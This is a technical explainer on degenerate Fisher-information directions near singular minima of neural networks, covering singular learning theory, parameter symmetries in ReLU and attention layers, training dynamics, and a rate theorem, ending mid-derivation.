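# Degenerate Fisher-information directions near singular minima of neural networks, and how to find them

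## What does it mean for Fisher information to degenerate at a minimum?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training searches for weights that minimize a loss, a measure of error on data. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. At many minima of the loss this matrix is degenerate, meaning that it is zero along some directions in weight space. A small move in such a direction leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) calls these dead directions, a term unrelated to the "dead ReLU", a hidden unit whose output is stuck at zero. The name is new, but neural-network theorists were running into the effects of the phenomenon by the early 1990s.

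Degeneracy matters mainly for how we measure a model's complexity. Classical statistics counts every parameter towards complexity, which is reasonable when every parameter affects the predictions. Where the Fisher matrix degenerates, some combinations of weights have almost no effect on the predictions, so a network with millions of weights can behave like a much smaller model.

### From predictions to the Fisher matrix

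A network with weights $w$ assigns to each input $x$ a probability distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$ over outputs $y$. For a classifier this is a list of class probabilities. For a network that predicts a number, the usual choice is a Gaussian of variance 1 centred on the network's output $f(x,w)$. The log-likelihood of one example is $\log p(y \mid x, w)$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the data, which is cross-entropy for the classifier and half the squared error plus a constant for the Gaussian.

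The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights, $s = \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)$. It has one entry per weight, the rate at which the log-probability of that output changes as the weight grows. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the score with itself:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, s\, s^{T} \right].$$

This average takes its inputs from the data and its outputs from the model's predictions. Many machine-learning papers use the training labels as outputs instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this is a different matrix, and that it is close to $F$ only where the model's distribution is close to the one that produced the data.

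The KL divergence $K(w)$ measures how far the model is from the true distribution $q(y \mid x)$:

$$K(w) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, w)\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero where the two distributions agree and positive everywhere else. It differs from the expected loss only by a constant, so both functions have the same minima.

Now suppose that the weights $w_0$ fit perfectly, and move away from them by a small step $\delta$. *A Unified Perspective on Natural Gradient Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) expands the divergence term by term. The constant term is zero because the two distributions coincide at $w_0$. The first-order term contains the average score, which is also zero: probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so a gain in probability for some outputs is a loss for others. The first term that can survive is the quadratic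 one, and its matrix is $F$:

$$K(w_0 + \delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{T} F(w_0)\, \delta + O(\lVert\delta\rVert^{3}).$$

At a perfect fit, $F$ is therefore the Hessian of $K$, the matrix of its second derivatives. Away from a perfect fit, the two differ. For squared error, Kunstner and colleagues split the Hessian into a part built from first derivatives of $f$, which is the Fisher matrix, and a part in which each residual multiplies a second derivative of $f$. The second part is zero when the residuals are zero.

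### Regular and singular minima

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) follows the statistician Sumio Watanabe in calling a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and $F$ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. In a regular model, a perfect fit occurs at only one point, and $K$ rises quadratically from it in every direction. Ordinary linear regression is regular as long as no input is a linear combination of the others.

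*The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the same terms to individual points, calling a model regular at $w$ if $F$ is positive definite there and singular at $w$ otherwise. A singular minimum is therefore a minimum at which $F$ has at least one zero eigenvalue, and a dead direction is a unit vector $u$ with $u^{T} F u = 0$. Since $u^{T} F u$ is the average of $(u \cdot s)^2$ and squares cannot cancel, it is zero only if essentially every term is zero. Moving along $u$ therefore does not change the predictions, to first order, on any input that the data distribution produces.

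A degenerate direction's eigenvalue also has to be exactly zero, not just small. Fisher matrices of regular models often have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, and physicists call the weakly constrained directions "sloppy". Shirodkar distinguishes sloppy directions from dead ones because a sloppy direction still has a small quadratic term. This distinction is much harder to draw on a computer than on paper, because rounding and sampling error perturb every eigenvalue.

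Dead directions differ in how $K$ behaves along them. A singular minimum often belongs to a continuous set of equally good weights, and some dead directions run along that set, where $K$ stays at zero. Others leave the set, and $K$ rises along them more slowly than a quadratic, for instance as the fourth power of the distance. In Shirodkar's example, $K = \theta_1^4 + \theta_2^2$, the origin is the only minimum, yet the $\theta_1$ direction is dead there.

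A point can be singular even if no two sets of weights give the same predictions. For example, a Gaussian of variance 1 with mean $\theta^3$ has a different distribution for every value of $\theta$, but its Fisher information is $F = 9\theta^4$, which vanishes at $\theta = 0$. If the true value is $\theta = 0$, the KL divergence from the truth is $K = \theta^6/2$, so a step of 0.1 raises $K$ by only $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the mean were $\theta$, the same step would raise $K$ by 0.005, ten thousand times as much. How fast $K$ rises along a direction where $F$ vanishes measures how flat that direction is, and it bears directly on the complexity of the model.

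The literature is not quite consistent about which of these directions count as dead. *Dead Directions* introduces a dead direction as one that crosses the set of optimal weights, while *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes it as tangent to that set. The condition $u^{T} F u = 0$ covers both, as does the formal definition in *Dead Directions*, which treats directions of exact symmetry as a limiting case.

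### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this has two linear layers with one weight each:

$$y = a\,b\,x + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and the inputs satisfy $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$. The log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12 (y - abx)^2$ plus a constant. Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives $(y - abx)\,b\,x$, and with respect to $b$ it gives $(y - abx)\,a\,x$, so the score is the vector $(b, a)$ multiplied by $(y - abx)\,x$. In the average outer product, the factor $(y - abx)^2$ contributes the noise variance, 1, and $x^2$ contributes another 1. What remains is

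$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $a^2b^2 - a^2b^2 = 0$ for every choice of weights. The eigenvalues are $0$ and $a^2 + b^2$, and the zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction $(a, -b)$. The predictions depend on the two weights only through their product. A small step along $(a,-b)$ scales one weight up and the other down by the same proportion, which keeps the product fixed to first order.

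If the true product is $c$, the divergence is $K = \tfrac12 (ab - c)^2$. When $c = 1$, the optimal weights form the hyperbola $ab = 1$. At the point $(1,1)$, every entry of $F$ is 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2, and the zero direction $(1,-1)$ is tangent to the hyperbola. Moving along the curve to $(2, \tfrac12)$ changes no predictions but raises the nonzero eigenvalue from 2 to 4.25. The size of that eigenvalue therefore depends partly on how the product is split between the two layers, while the number of zero eigenvalues is the same all along the curve.

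A straight step from $(1,1)$ in the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ leaves the hyperbola, unlike a slide along the curve, but only at second order. At distance $t$ the product is $1 - t^2/2$, so $K = t^4/8$.

Now let $c = 0$. The optimal weights are the two axes, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, which cross at the origin. At a point $(a, 0)$ with $a \neq 0$, the only nonzero entry of $F$ is $a^2$, so the direction along the axis is dead and the direction across it is regular. At the origin $F = 0$, so every direction is dead. Moving from the origin along either axis keeps $K$ at zero. Along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the product $ab$ is $t^2/2$ and again $K = t^4/8$, but this time the direction leaves the set of optimal weights.

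So $K$ equals $t^4/8$ along both lines, and the quadratic form $u^{T} F u$ grows as $t^2$ along both, so neither distinguishes the two situations. The difference is that a curved path leaving $(1,1)$ in the direction $(1,-1)$ can keep $K$ at exactly zero, while no smooth path leaving the origin along the diagonal can. This is a practical problem for anyone who scans a trained network along straight lines. Shirodkar acknowledges in *Measuring Dead Directions* that a curved symmetry scanned along its tangent, judged by growth rate alone, looks like a direction that leaves the set.

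Adding a nonlinearity can remove much of the degeneracy. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) studies a network with one hidden unit, $y = v \tanh(w \cdot x)$ plus noise. Its output is zero whenever $v = 0$ or $w = 0$, whatever the other weight is, and $F$ degenerates on that set, much as it does in the case $c = 0$. But because tanh is nonlinear, scaling one nonzero weight up and the other down by the same factor changes the function. With a single input, $F$ is invertible wherever both weights are nonzero, and the only other weights that give the same function are $(-v, -w)$. ReLU networks are closer to the linear example. Murfet and colleagues show that in a feedforward ReLU network $F$ is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

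### Two traditions

Two schools of theory arrived at this fact from different starting points. Information geometry, which Shun-ichi Amari developed, treats $F$ as a metric, a rule that measures the length of a step in weight space by how much it changes the model's distribution. Much of the theory requires the inverse of $F$, which does not exist at a singular point. For example, natural gradient descent multiplies the ordinary gradient by $F^{-1}$, and the Cramér–Rao theorem uses $F^{-1}/n$ to limit how precisely $n$ examples can determine the parameters.

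According to Amari and colleagues, when the Fisher information degenerates, the errors of maximum-likelihood estimates no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, however much data there is. The standard criteria for choosing a model's size also lose their justification, and training slows to a plateau near singular points. They credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui with first noticing the problem in 1993, when the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter, chose network sizes poorly.

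Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the degenerate case. His *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* tied the failure of Gaussian asymptotics in layered networks to their singular Fisher matrices. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) explains that no quadratic form approximates $K$ near the set of optimal weights, which makes it hard to determine how much of weight space is close to optimal. Watanabe's solution uses a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees a change of coordinates after which $K$ is locally a product of powers of the coordinates. The two-weight model with $c = 0$ already has that form, since $K = \tfrac12 a^2 b^2$. The exponents then yield the learning coefficient, Watanabe's measure of effective complexity. Finding suitable coordinates for a large network is infeasible in practice.

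Murfet and colleagues froze the early layers of a small network and averaged its predictions over plausible values of the last two weight matrices, which have 18 weights in all. In half of their setups these two matrices multiply each other directly, a larger version of $a \cdot b$. They measured how fast the prediction error fell as the sample size $n$ grew, expressed as a coefficient of $1/n$. With one frozen hidden layer and linear final layers, sampling the weights gave a coefficient of 9.7. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the spread of plausible weights with a Gaussian built from the inverse Hessian, gave infinity in all four setups. Degeneracy probably doesn't fully explain this failure, because the approximation also did poorly when applied to the last matrix alone, where the researchers expected it to be sound. There it gave about 2,155, against 6.4 for sampling.

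*Dead Directions* presents the two schools as mostly separate and says that information geometry does not address the set of optimal weights. That seems too strong. The 2006 article by Amari and colleagues studies those points at length, and Nielsen (2019) and a co-author have since proposed a version of the geometry that allows the metric to degenerate. Information geometry did lack a general counterpart to Watanabe's learning coefficient.

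### When no weights fit exactly

Nearly everything above assumes that the true distribution is realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. Real data do not meet this assumption, and Murfet and colleagues list the unrealizable case among the theory's open problems.

This does not affect a dead direction if moving along it leaves the network's function unchanged, because the loss is then unchanged on any data. But if the function changes at higher order, the loss can have curvature along that direction. Tying the two weights of the example together gives the model $y = a^2 x + \varepsilon$. If the true slope is $-1$, which no real $a$ can produce, the best available weight is $a = 0$, where $F = 4a^2$ vanishes. But $K = \tfrac12 (a^2 + 1)^2$ rises from its minimum as $a^2$, so the loss has curvature along a direction where the Fisher information is zero. With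 a true slope of $-0.01$, the curvature is a hundred times smaller. This is consistent with the bound that Kunstner and colleagues prove, under which the gap between the Hessian and $F$ closes as the residuals shrink. For a network that fits its data well, a zero of $F$ is a good guide to a flat loss, though not a guarantee of one.

A singularity can matter even when the truth does not lie exactly on it. Watanabe and Amari studied this case in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*. In the two-weight model with $c = 0.01$, the origin is no longer optimal, but $K$ there is only 0.00005. The expected difference in total log-likelihood between the origin and the truth therefore reaches 1 only after about 20,000 examples. With far fewer examples, the model behaves roughly as if the truth were $c = 0$.

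Watanabe's results extend beyond realizable truths under a condition called relatively finite variance. This condition requires all optimal weights to give the same distribution, and it limits how much the log-likelihood ratio between optimal and other weights can fluctuate relative to its average. Realizable truths meet it automatically. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) say in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

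## Which features of a network create dead directions?

Some dead directions come from a network's architecture and exist at every setting of the weights, including the random initialization. Others appear only at particular weights, for instance where a hidden unit stops contributing to the output, and a few come from the data. Because the architectural ones exist before training, we need to count them before interpreting the dead directions of a trained network.

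### Continuous symmetries

A continuous symmetry lets the weights change gradually while the network's function stays the same. The log-probability of every output is constant along such a path, so the score is perpendicular to the path and the path's direction is dead. This is true everywhere in weight space, not only at minima. Discrete symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units, don't create dead directions because they give the same function at a separate point in weight space. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) likewise notes that swapping two attention heads relabels them without creating a flat direction.

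*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common components. The best known is that of ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's function. Each hidden unit has its own $c$, so a layer of $h$ units has $h$ dead directions. With tanh, only $c = -1$ works, a discrete symmetry that adds no dead directions.

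Classifiers have another symmetry at the output. Softmax turns the final scores, or logits, into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every output bias therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives one dead direction. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row of the output matrix also leaves them unchanged, because it shifts every logit by $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden layer. If that layer has 768 entries, this gives 768 more dead directions.

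In transformers, the networks behind current language models, most of the known symmetry directions are in the attention layers. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and by $W_K$ to get a key. The inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. These scores depend on the two matrices only through $W_Q W_K^T$, so for any invertible matrix $S$ the change

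$$W_Q \to W_Q S, \qquad W_K \to W_K (S^{-1})^T$$

has no effect, because $S$ and $S^{-1}$ cancel in the product. If queries and keys have $d_h$ entries, $S$ has $d_h^2$ entries that can all vary independently near the identity, which makes $d_h^2$ dead directions. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, which carry the information that the head passes on, also matter only through their product. They contribute another $d_h^2$.

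Take a model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64-dimensional heads, which is the shape of the smallest GPT-2. Its attention symmetries give

$$12 \cdot 12 \cdot 2 \cdot 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$$

dead directions, one for every 24 weights in the attention matrices. Biases add a few more. Adding any vector to a head's key bias shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, and the softmax inside the head ignores the shift. That makes 64 further directions per head, or 9,216 in all.

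This count depends on how the model encodes token order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that sinusoidal encodings, which add a position vector to each input, leave the symmetries unchanged. Rotary encodings, now widely used in language models, reduce them. They rotate queries and keys by position-dependent angles, which puts a rotation matrix between $W_Q$ and $W_K^T$, so $S$ and $S^{-1}$ cancel only if $S$ commutes with every one of these rotations. The rotations act on pairs of coordinates, so $S$ can only rotate and scale each pair, which leaves two free numbers per pair and $d_h$ in total. For the example above, the query–key share drops from 4,096 directions per head to 64, and the total drops to 599,040.

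Many recent models also let several query heads share one set of keys and values. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that such a group of heads has only one free change of basis for queries and keys and one for values and outputs. If the 12 heads of each layer shared four sets of keys and values and the model didn't use rotary encoding, these changes of basis would create 393,216 dead directions in total.

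| Component | Change that keeps the function | Dead directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer with $h$ units | Incoming weights and bias times $c$, outgoing weights divided by $c$, for each unit | $h$ |
| Batch normalization of $h$ units | Incoming weights times $c$, for each unit | $h$ |
| Softmax output, biases | Same constant added to every bias | 1 |
| Softmax output, weights | Same vector added to every row | Width of the last hidden layer |
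| Query and key, one head | Any invertible change of basis | $d_h^2$ |
| Query and key with rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair | $d_h$ |
| Value and output, one head | Any invertible change of basis | $d_h^2$ |
| Two linear layers, $h$ units between them | Any invertible change of basis | $h^2$ |

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) uses narrower versions of two of these symmetries. It applies a single factor $c$ to a whole ReLU layer, and for attention it uses only rotations, which account for 2,016 of the 4,096 dimensions of $S$. It also covers a separate rescaling symmetry in the scale parameters of LayerNorm, a layer that normalizes each token's vector.

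### Is the list complete?

Tran and colleagues show that if two single attention layers compute the same function, a change of basis and a reordering of heads always turn one into the other. Their result assumes that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same product $W_Q W_K^T$, which is true for almost all weights. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) identifies the same group of symmetries as the largest possible for attention without rotary encoding.

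Nobody has a complete list of the sources of dead directions in a whole transformer, so adding up the directions found in each layer gives only a lower bound. Tran and colleagues credit Theus and co-authors with a symmetry that spans layers. It applies to transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its overall size. We can rotate every token's vector and undo the rotation in each matrix that takes it as input. With 768-dimensional vectors, this adds $768 \cdot 767 / 2 = 294{,}528$ directions.

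The most precise results are for networks with polynomial activation functions, because algebraic geometry applies to them directly. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's function with respect to its weights. For generic weights, meaning all weights outside a set of lower dimension, the set of weights giving the same function has dimension equal to the number of weights minus the rank of the Jacobian. $F$ has this same number of zero eigenvalues if the outputs are Gaussian and the inputs cover an open region, so every dead direction at generic weights of a polynomial network is a symmetry direction. The number of dead directions at a random initialization is therefore the number due to the architecture, and any additional ones after training come from the particular weights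 that training reached.

At almost all weights, some polynomial networks have no dead directions. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, prove that in a fully connected network with a generic polynomial activation of high enough degree, almost every function comes from only finitely many settings of the weights. Their proof requires a degree above 14,400 for one hidden layer of ten units, though they expect that a much lower degree would suffice. The result is stronger for single-channel convolutional networks, which slide one small filter across the input at each layer. With a suitable polynomial activation, their Jacobian has full rank at all weights except those for which the network outputs zero everywhere, so dead directions are not inevitable in layered models. However, *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that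 these results do not automatically extend to every network that reuses weights.

In ReLU networks, a unit whose input is negative on all the data outputs zero, and it still does so after any small change to its weights. All the incoming and outgoing weights of such a "dead ReLU" are therefore dead directions. This happens throughout whole regions of weight space, so no single count of dead directions describes almost all weights. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby and co-authors studied such hidden symmetries and found that the rank of the Jacobian can differ even between weights that compute the same function. In their experiments, networks without hidden symmetries became more common as the inputs and layers got wider, and rarer as the networks got deeper.

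### Dead and duplicated units

The two classical cases of weight-specific degeneracy already occur in a network with one hidden layer. Take $n$ inputs and two hidden units:

$$y = v_1 \tanh(w_1 \cdot x) + v_2 \tanh(w_2 \cdot x) + \varepsilon.$$

As in the network with one hidden unit, setting $v_2 = 0$ makes all $n$ incoming weights of the second unit dead. If $w_2 = 0$ as well, the unit's outgoing weight is dead too. A unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero is called a dead unit, and here it contributes $n + 1$ dead directions.

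Now suppose both units are active but have the same incoming weights, $w_1 = w_2 = w$. The output is then $(v_1 + v_2)\tanh(w \cdot x)$. Raising $v_1$ and lowering $v_2$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so this is a symmetry direction. We can also move $w_1$ by $a$ and $w_2$ by $b$, with $v_1 a + v_2 b = 0$. The first-order changes in the output cancel, but the second-order ones generally don't, so these $n$ directions are dead without being symmetry directions. A duplicated unit therefore also adds $n + 1$ dead directions. With 100 inputs, that is 101 of the 202 independent directions in weight space.

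In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu (1996) showed that the information matrix of a network of this kind with one hidden layer is singular exactly when the network could do without one of its hidden units. This happens when a unit has zero outgoing weights, when a unit has zero incoming weights and so outputs a constant, or when two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Fukumizu needed the condition because he was choosing which training examples to collect next with a method based on the Fisher matrix, and the method failed when the matrix was singular. To prevent this, he removed surplus units during training.

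The plateaus that Amari and colleagues described in 2006 occur even when the best weights are regular, because weights that come close to a singular region take a long time to leave it. Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, work out how this happens for two hidden units with a smooth, S-shaped activation function $\varphi$. They replace the original weights with the sum $v = v_1 + v_2$, the weighted average $w$ of the two incoming weight vectors, their difference $u = w_2 - w_1$, and the imbalance $z = (v_2 - v_1)/v$. Near $u = 0$, the pair $(w, v)$ quickly settles at the values with which a single unit best imitates the target. From then on, to leading order,

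$$\dot u = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\, v\,(1 - z^2)\, H u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the average of $e\,\varphi''(w \cdot x)\, x x^T$, with $e$ the remaining error.

The right-hand side is proportional to $u$, so two nearly identical units have almost no gradient to separate them. If all eigenvalues of $vH$ are negative, the units merge when $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same sign, which makes $1 - z^2$ positive, and move apart when they have opposite signs, which makes it negative. One part of the singular region therefore attracts the weights while another repels them. Between the two, the weights drift at a rate of order $|u|^2$, and the loss barely changes until they reach the repelling part.

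### Spare rank in products of matrices

Matrix products have a related problem when they contain more capacity than the function needs. Take a linear network $y = W_2 W_1 x$ with $n$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and $m$ outputs, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the ranks of $W_1$ and $W_2$. A small change in the weights alters the product by $\Delta W_2\, W_1 + W_2\, \Delta W_1$. Such alterations span a space of dimension $m r_1 + n r_2 - r_1 r_2$. If the inputs vary in every direction, the number of dead directions is what remains:

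$$h(m + n) - (m r_1 + n r_2 - r_1 r_2).$$

When both matrices have rank $h$, this equals $h^2$, which the change of basis already explains. The number rises when either matrix has rank below $h$. With ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, the network has 100 weights and, at full rank, 25 dead directions. If the target has rank 2, there are 64 dead directions when both matrices have rank 2, and 40 when $W_1$ keeps rank 5 and only $W_2$ drops to rank 2. These last two solutions can compute the same function, so the number of dead directions depends on the weights as well as on the function.

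The same arithmetic applies to the product $W_Q W_K^T$ in attention. A head of dimension 64 that reads 768-dimensional vectors and doesn't use rotary encoding has 4,096 dead directions if both matrices have full rank. If both have rank 32, it has 50,176, about twelve times as many.

Depth adds dead directions even when there is no spare rank. A product of $L$ matrices of size $D \times D$ has $L D^2$ weights, but the resulting matrix has only $D^2$ entries, so at full rank $(L-1)D^2$ directions are dead. In a ten-layer linear network, that is 90% of all directions. A ReLU between two layers removes most of this freedom, because the only continuous changes of basis that commute with it are rescalings of individual units.

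### Inputs that never vary

Data can also create dead directions. If some linear combination of inputs is zero on every example, $u \cdot x = 0$, then adding a multiple of $u$ to a first-layer unit's incoming weights doesn't change the unit's output on any example. Amari and colleagues give the example of two inputs that are always equal, for which $u = (1, -1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Each first-layer unit has its own copy of the direction, so if 50 pixels are black (zero) in every image and the layer has 100 units, the data add 5,000 dead directions. A pixel that is constant but not black has the same effect if the units have biases, because a change in the bias can offset a change in the pixel's weight.

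Deeper layers receive activations instead of raw inputs, so their inputs depend on the weights before them. For example, two duplicated units always have equal activations, so raising one unit's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the next layer's input unchanged. First-layer dead directions that come from the data are present before training, as architectural symmetries are, but moving along them can change the predictions on inputs from outside the data distribution, such as an image with a white pixel where the data never has one.

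A small sample can also make a direction look dead when it isn't. With one output and 1,000 examples, an estimate of the Fisher matrix $F$ has rank at most 1,000, however many weights the network has. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) search automatically for weight changes that preserve the output on a given batch, and find some in pretrained transformers. Such a change may still alter the output on other inputs from the same distribution.

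### Is training drawn to degenerate weights?

Training can be attracted only to degeneracy that appears at particular weights, since architectural symmetries are present at all weights. Dead units are the clearest case for attraction, because the gradient on all of a dead unit's weights is zero and gradient descent never revives it. Shahverdi and colleagues show that, for polynomial networks with $\varphi(0) = 0$, weights with dead units are critical points of the squared error for a non-negligible set of targets. They do not determine whether these points are minima or saddles. The distinction matters because gradient descent without noise normally leaves a saddle from almost every starting point.

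Gradient noise can shrink a unit toward zero even when the average step would enlarge it. Near a dead unit, the noise shrinks along with the unit's weights, so it acts roughly like multiplication by a random factor. Suppose that each step multiplies the unit's size by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the size by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical unit has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size. Shahverdi and colleagues cite Chen and co-authors for the general argument that noise can turn critical points into attractors, but find no comparable pull in their convolutional networks. They also point to experiments by Blumenfeld and co-authors in which convolutional networks that started with almost all weights at zero still learned well.

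Gradient descent also has constraints that can keep a unit from dying. In the limit of very small steps, the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU unit keeps the squared norm of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights constant. This difference is zero at a dead unit, so a unit that starts with unequal norms cannot die. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, removes this constraint by driving the difference to zero exponentially. Larger steps can also change the difference. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the corresponding quantities for attention in a language model and found that some parameter blocks conserved them less and less well over a long run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

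*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a blog post, runs SGD on losses with one or two weights. With a large enough learning rate, runs escaped from a sharp, regular minimum to a degenerate one. On another loss, SGD zigzagged along a valley of minima until it reached a more degenerate point. But when the valley was degenerate in both directions, runs stopped partway, although no barrier blocked them. They stopped because gradient noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature in these models, so SGD receives almost no noise along a dead direction. A run can therefore get stuck at degenerate weights that did not attract it, and these may not be the most degenerate weights available.

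Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. If the process settles locally, its distribution is the Bayesian posterior, modified to account for how easily SGD can reach each region. When data are plentiful, the Bayesian posterior favours the most degenerate of equally good weights. Their derivation assumes large batches and a learning coefficient that is roughly constant nearby, so little can be concluded from it about early training.

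Singular regions may attract training less strongly in larger networks. In the 2018 analysis by Amari and colleagues, connecting many two-unit networks into a larger one removes the attracting part of the singular regions if the best weights lie outside those regions. Saddle points with nearly zero curvature remain and can still slow training. The analysis does not cover ReLU networks.

The choice of optimizer also affects degeneracy. Shirodkar modified the Adam optimizer to take the network's symmetries into account. In a vision transformer trained with weight decay, the modified version compressed spare capacity that standard Adam left intact, and it reached a validation loss of 1.71, compared with 2.12 for standard Adam. When he applied the same idea to another optimizer, Muon, the effect on degeneracy reversed, and the modified version ended at a less degenerate minimum than plain Muon.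 With modified Muon, ten of eleven runs of a 24-layer transformer began to generalize long after fitting the training data ("grokking"), while none did with plain Muon.

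## How flat is a dead direction, and what does flatness say about complexity?

The number of dead directions at a minimum does not show how flat each one is. To grade them, take weights $w_0$ that fit perfectly and move along the straight line $w_0 + tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector. If the model is smooth enough, $K$ grows from zero as some power of $t$, and that power has to be even because $K$ cannot be negative on either side of the minimum:

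$$K(w_0 + tu) = c\,t^{2k} + O(t^{2k+1}), \qquad c > 0.$$

The integer $k$ is the direction's KL order. Order 1 is the regular case, in which $K$ rises quadratically. Dead directions have order 2 or more, and a higher order means a flatter direction. If $K$ stays at zero along the whole line, the direction has no finite order. This happens for symmetry directions when the symmetry moves the weights in a straight line. If it moves them along a curve, the tangent direction usually has a finite order. For example, the two-weight network at $(1,1)$ has $K = t^4/8$ along the tangent, so the order is 2.

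The simplest model with any chosen order is a Gaussian of variance 1 with mean $\theta^k$, when the true mean is zero. Its divergence is $K = \theta^{2k}/2$. The score is $(y - \theta^k)\,k\theta^{k-1}$, and since $(y-\theta^k)^2$ averages 1 under the model, the Fisher information is

$$F(\theta) = k^2\,\theta^{2k-2}.$$

The earlier example with mean $\theta^3$ is the case $k = 3$. It compares with the first two orders as follows:

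| $k$ | $K$ at $\theta = 0.1$ | $F$ at $\theta = 0.1$ | $F$ at $\theta = 0.01$ | $F$ at $\theta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.04 | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0 |
| 3 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

At the minimum, $F$ is zero for both $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, so we can distinguish the two cases only from the values of $F$ nearby. When $\theta$ shrinks tenfold, $F$ falls by a factor of 100 for $k = 2$ and 10,000 for $k = 3$.

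### The rate theorem

Shirodkar proves in *Dead Directions* that the same pattern holds for a dead direction among many weights. As $t$ goes to zero, both $u^{T} F(w_0 + tu)\,u$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $F(w_0 + tu)$ shrink in proportion to $t^{2(k-1)}$. The theorem has three assumptions:

- All directions orthogonal to $u$ are regular, so $F$ is positive definite on them at $w_0$ and nearby.
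- The first nonzero term in the expansion of the log-probability along $u$ is not a linear combination of the scores in the other directions.
- That expansion converges well enough for its averages and squares to behave like those of its leading term.

The proof starts by expanding the log-probability along the line:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x, w_0 + tu)}{p(y \mid x, w_0)} = a_1 t + a_2 t^2 + a_3 t^3 + \dots$$

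Each coefficient $a_j$ depends on the example $(x, y)$, and $a_1$ is the ordinary score along $u$. Averaging over the true distribution gives two equations. Because probabilities sum to one, the ratio inside the logarithm averages to 1. And $K$ is minus the average of the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{a_1 t + a_2 t^2 + \dots}\right] = 1, \qquad K = -\mathbb{E}\left[a_1 t + a_2 t^2 + \dots\right].$$

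The $t^2$ terms of the first equation give $\mathbb{E}[a_2] + \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[a_1^2] = 0$, so the $t^2$ coefficient of $K$, which is $-\mathbb{E}[a_2]$, equals $\tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[a_1^2]$. If $k \geq 2$, this coefficient is zero, so $a_1 = 0$ on essentially every example, because $a_1^2$ is never negative.

With $a_1$ gone, the same argument applies to the $t^4$ terms. The $t^4$ coefficient of $K$ equals $\tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[a_2^2]$, so $a_2$ also vanishes if $k \geq 3$. Repeating this removes every coefficient up to $a_{k-1}$ and leaves $c = \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[a_k^2]$. The score along $u$ at distance $t$ is the derivative of the expansion, which now begins with $k\,a_k\,t^{k-1}$. Squaring and averaging gives

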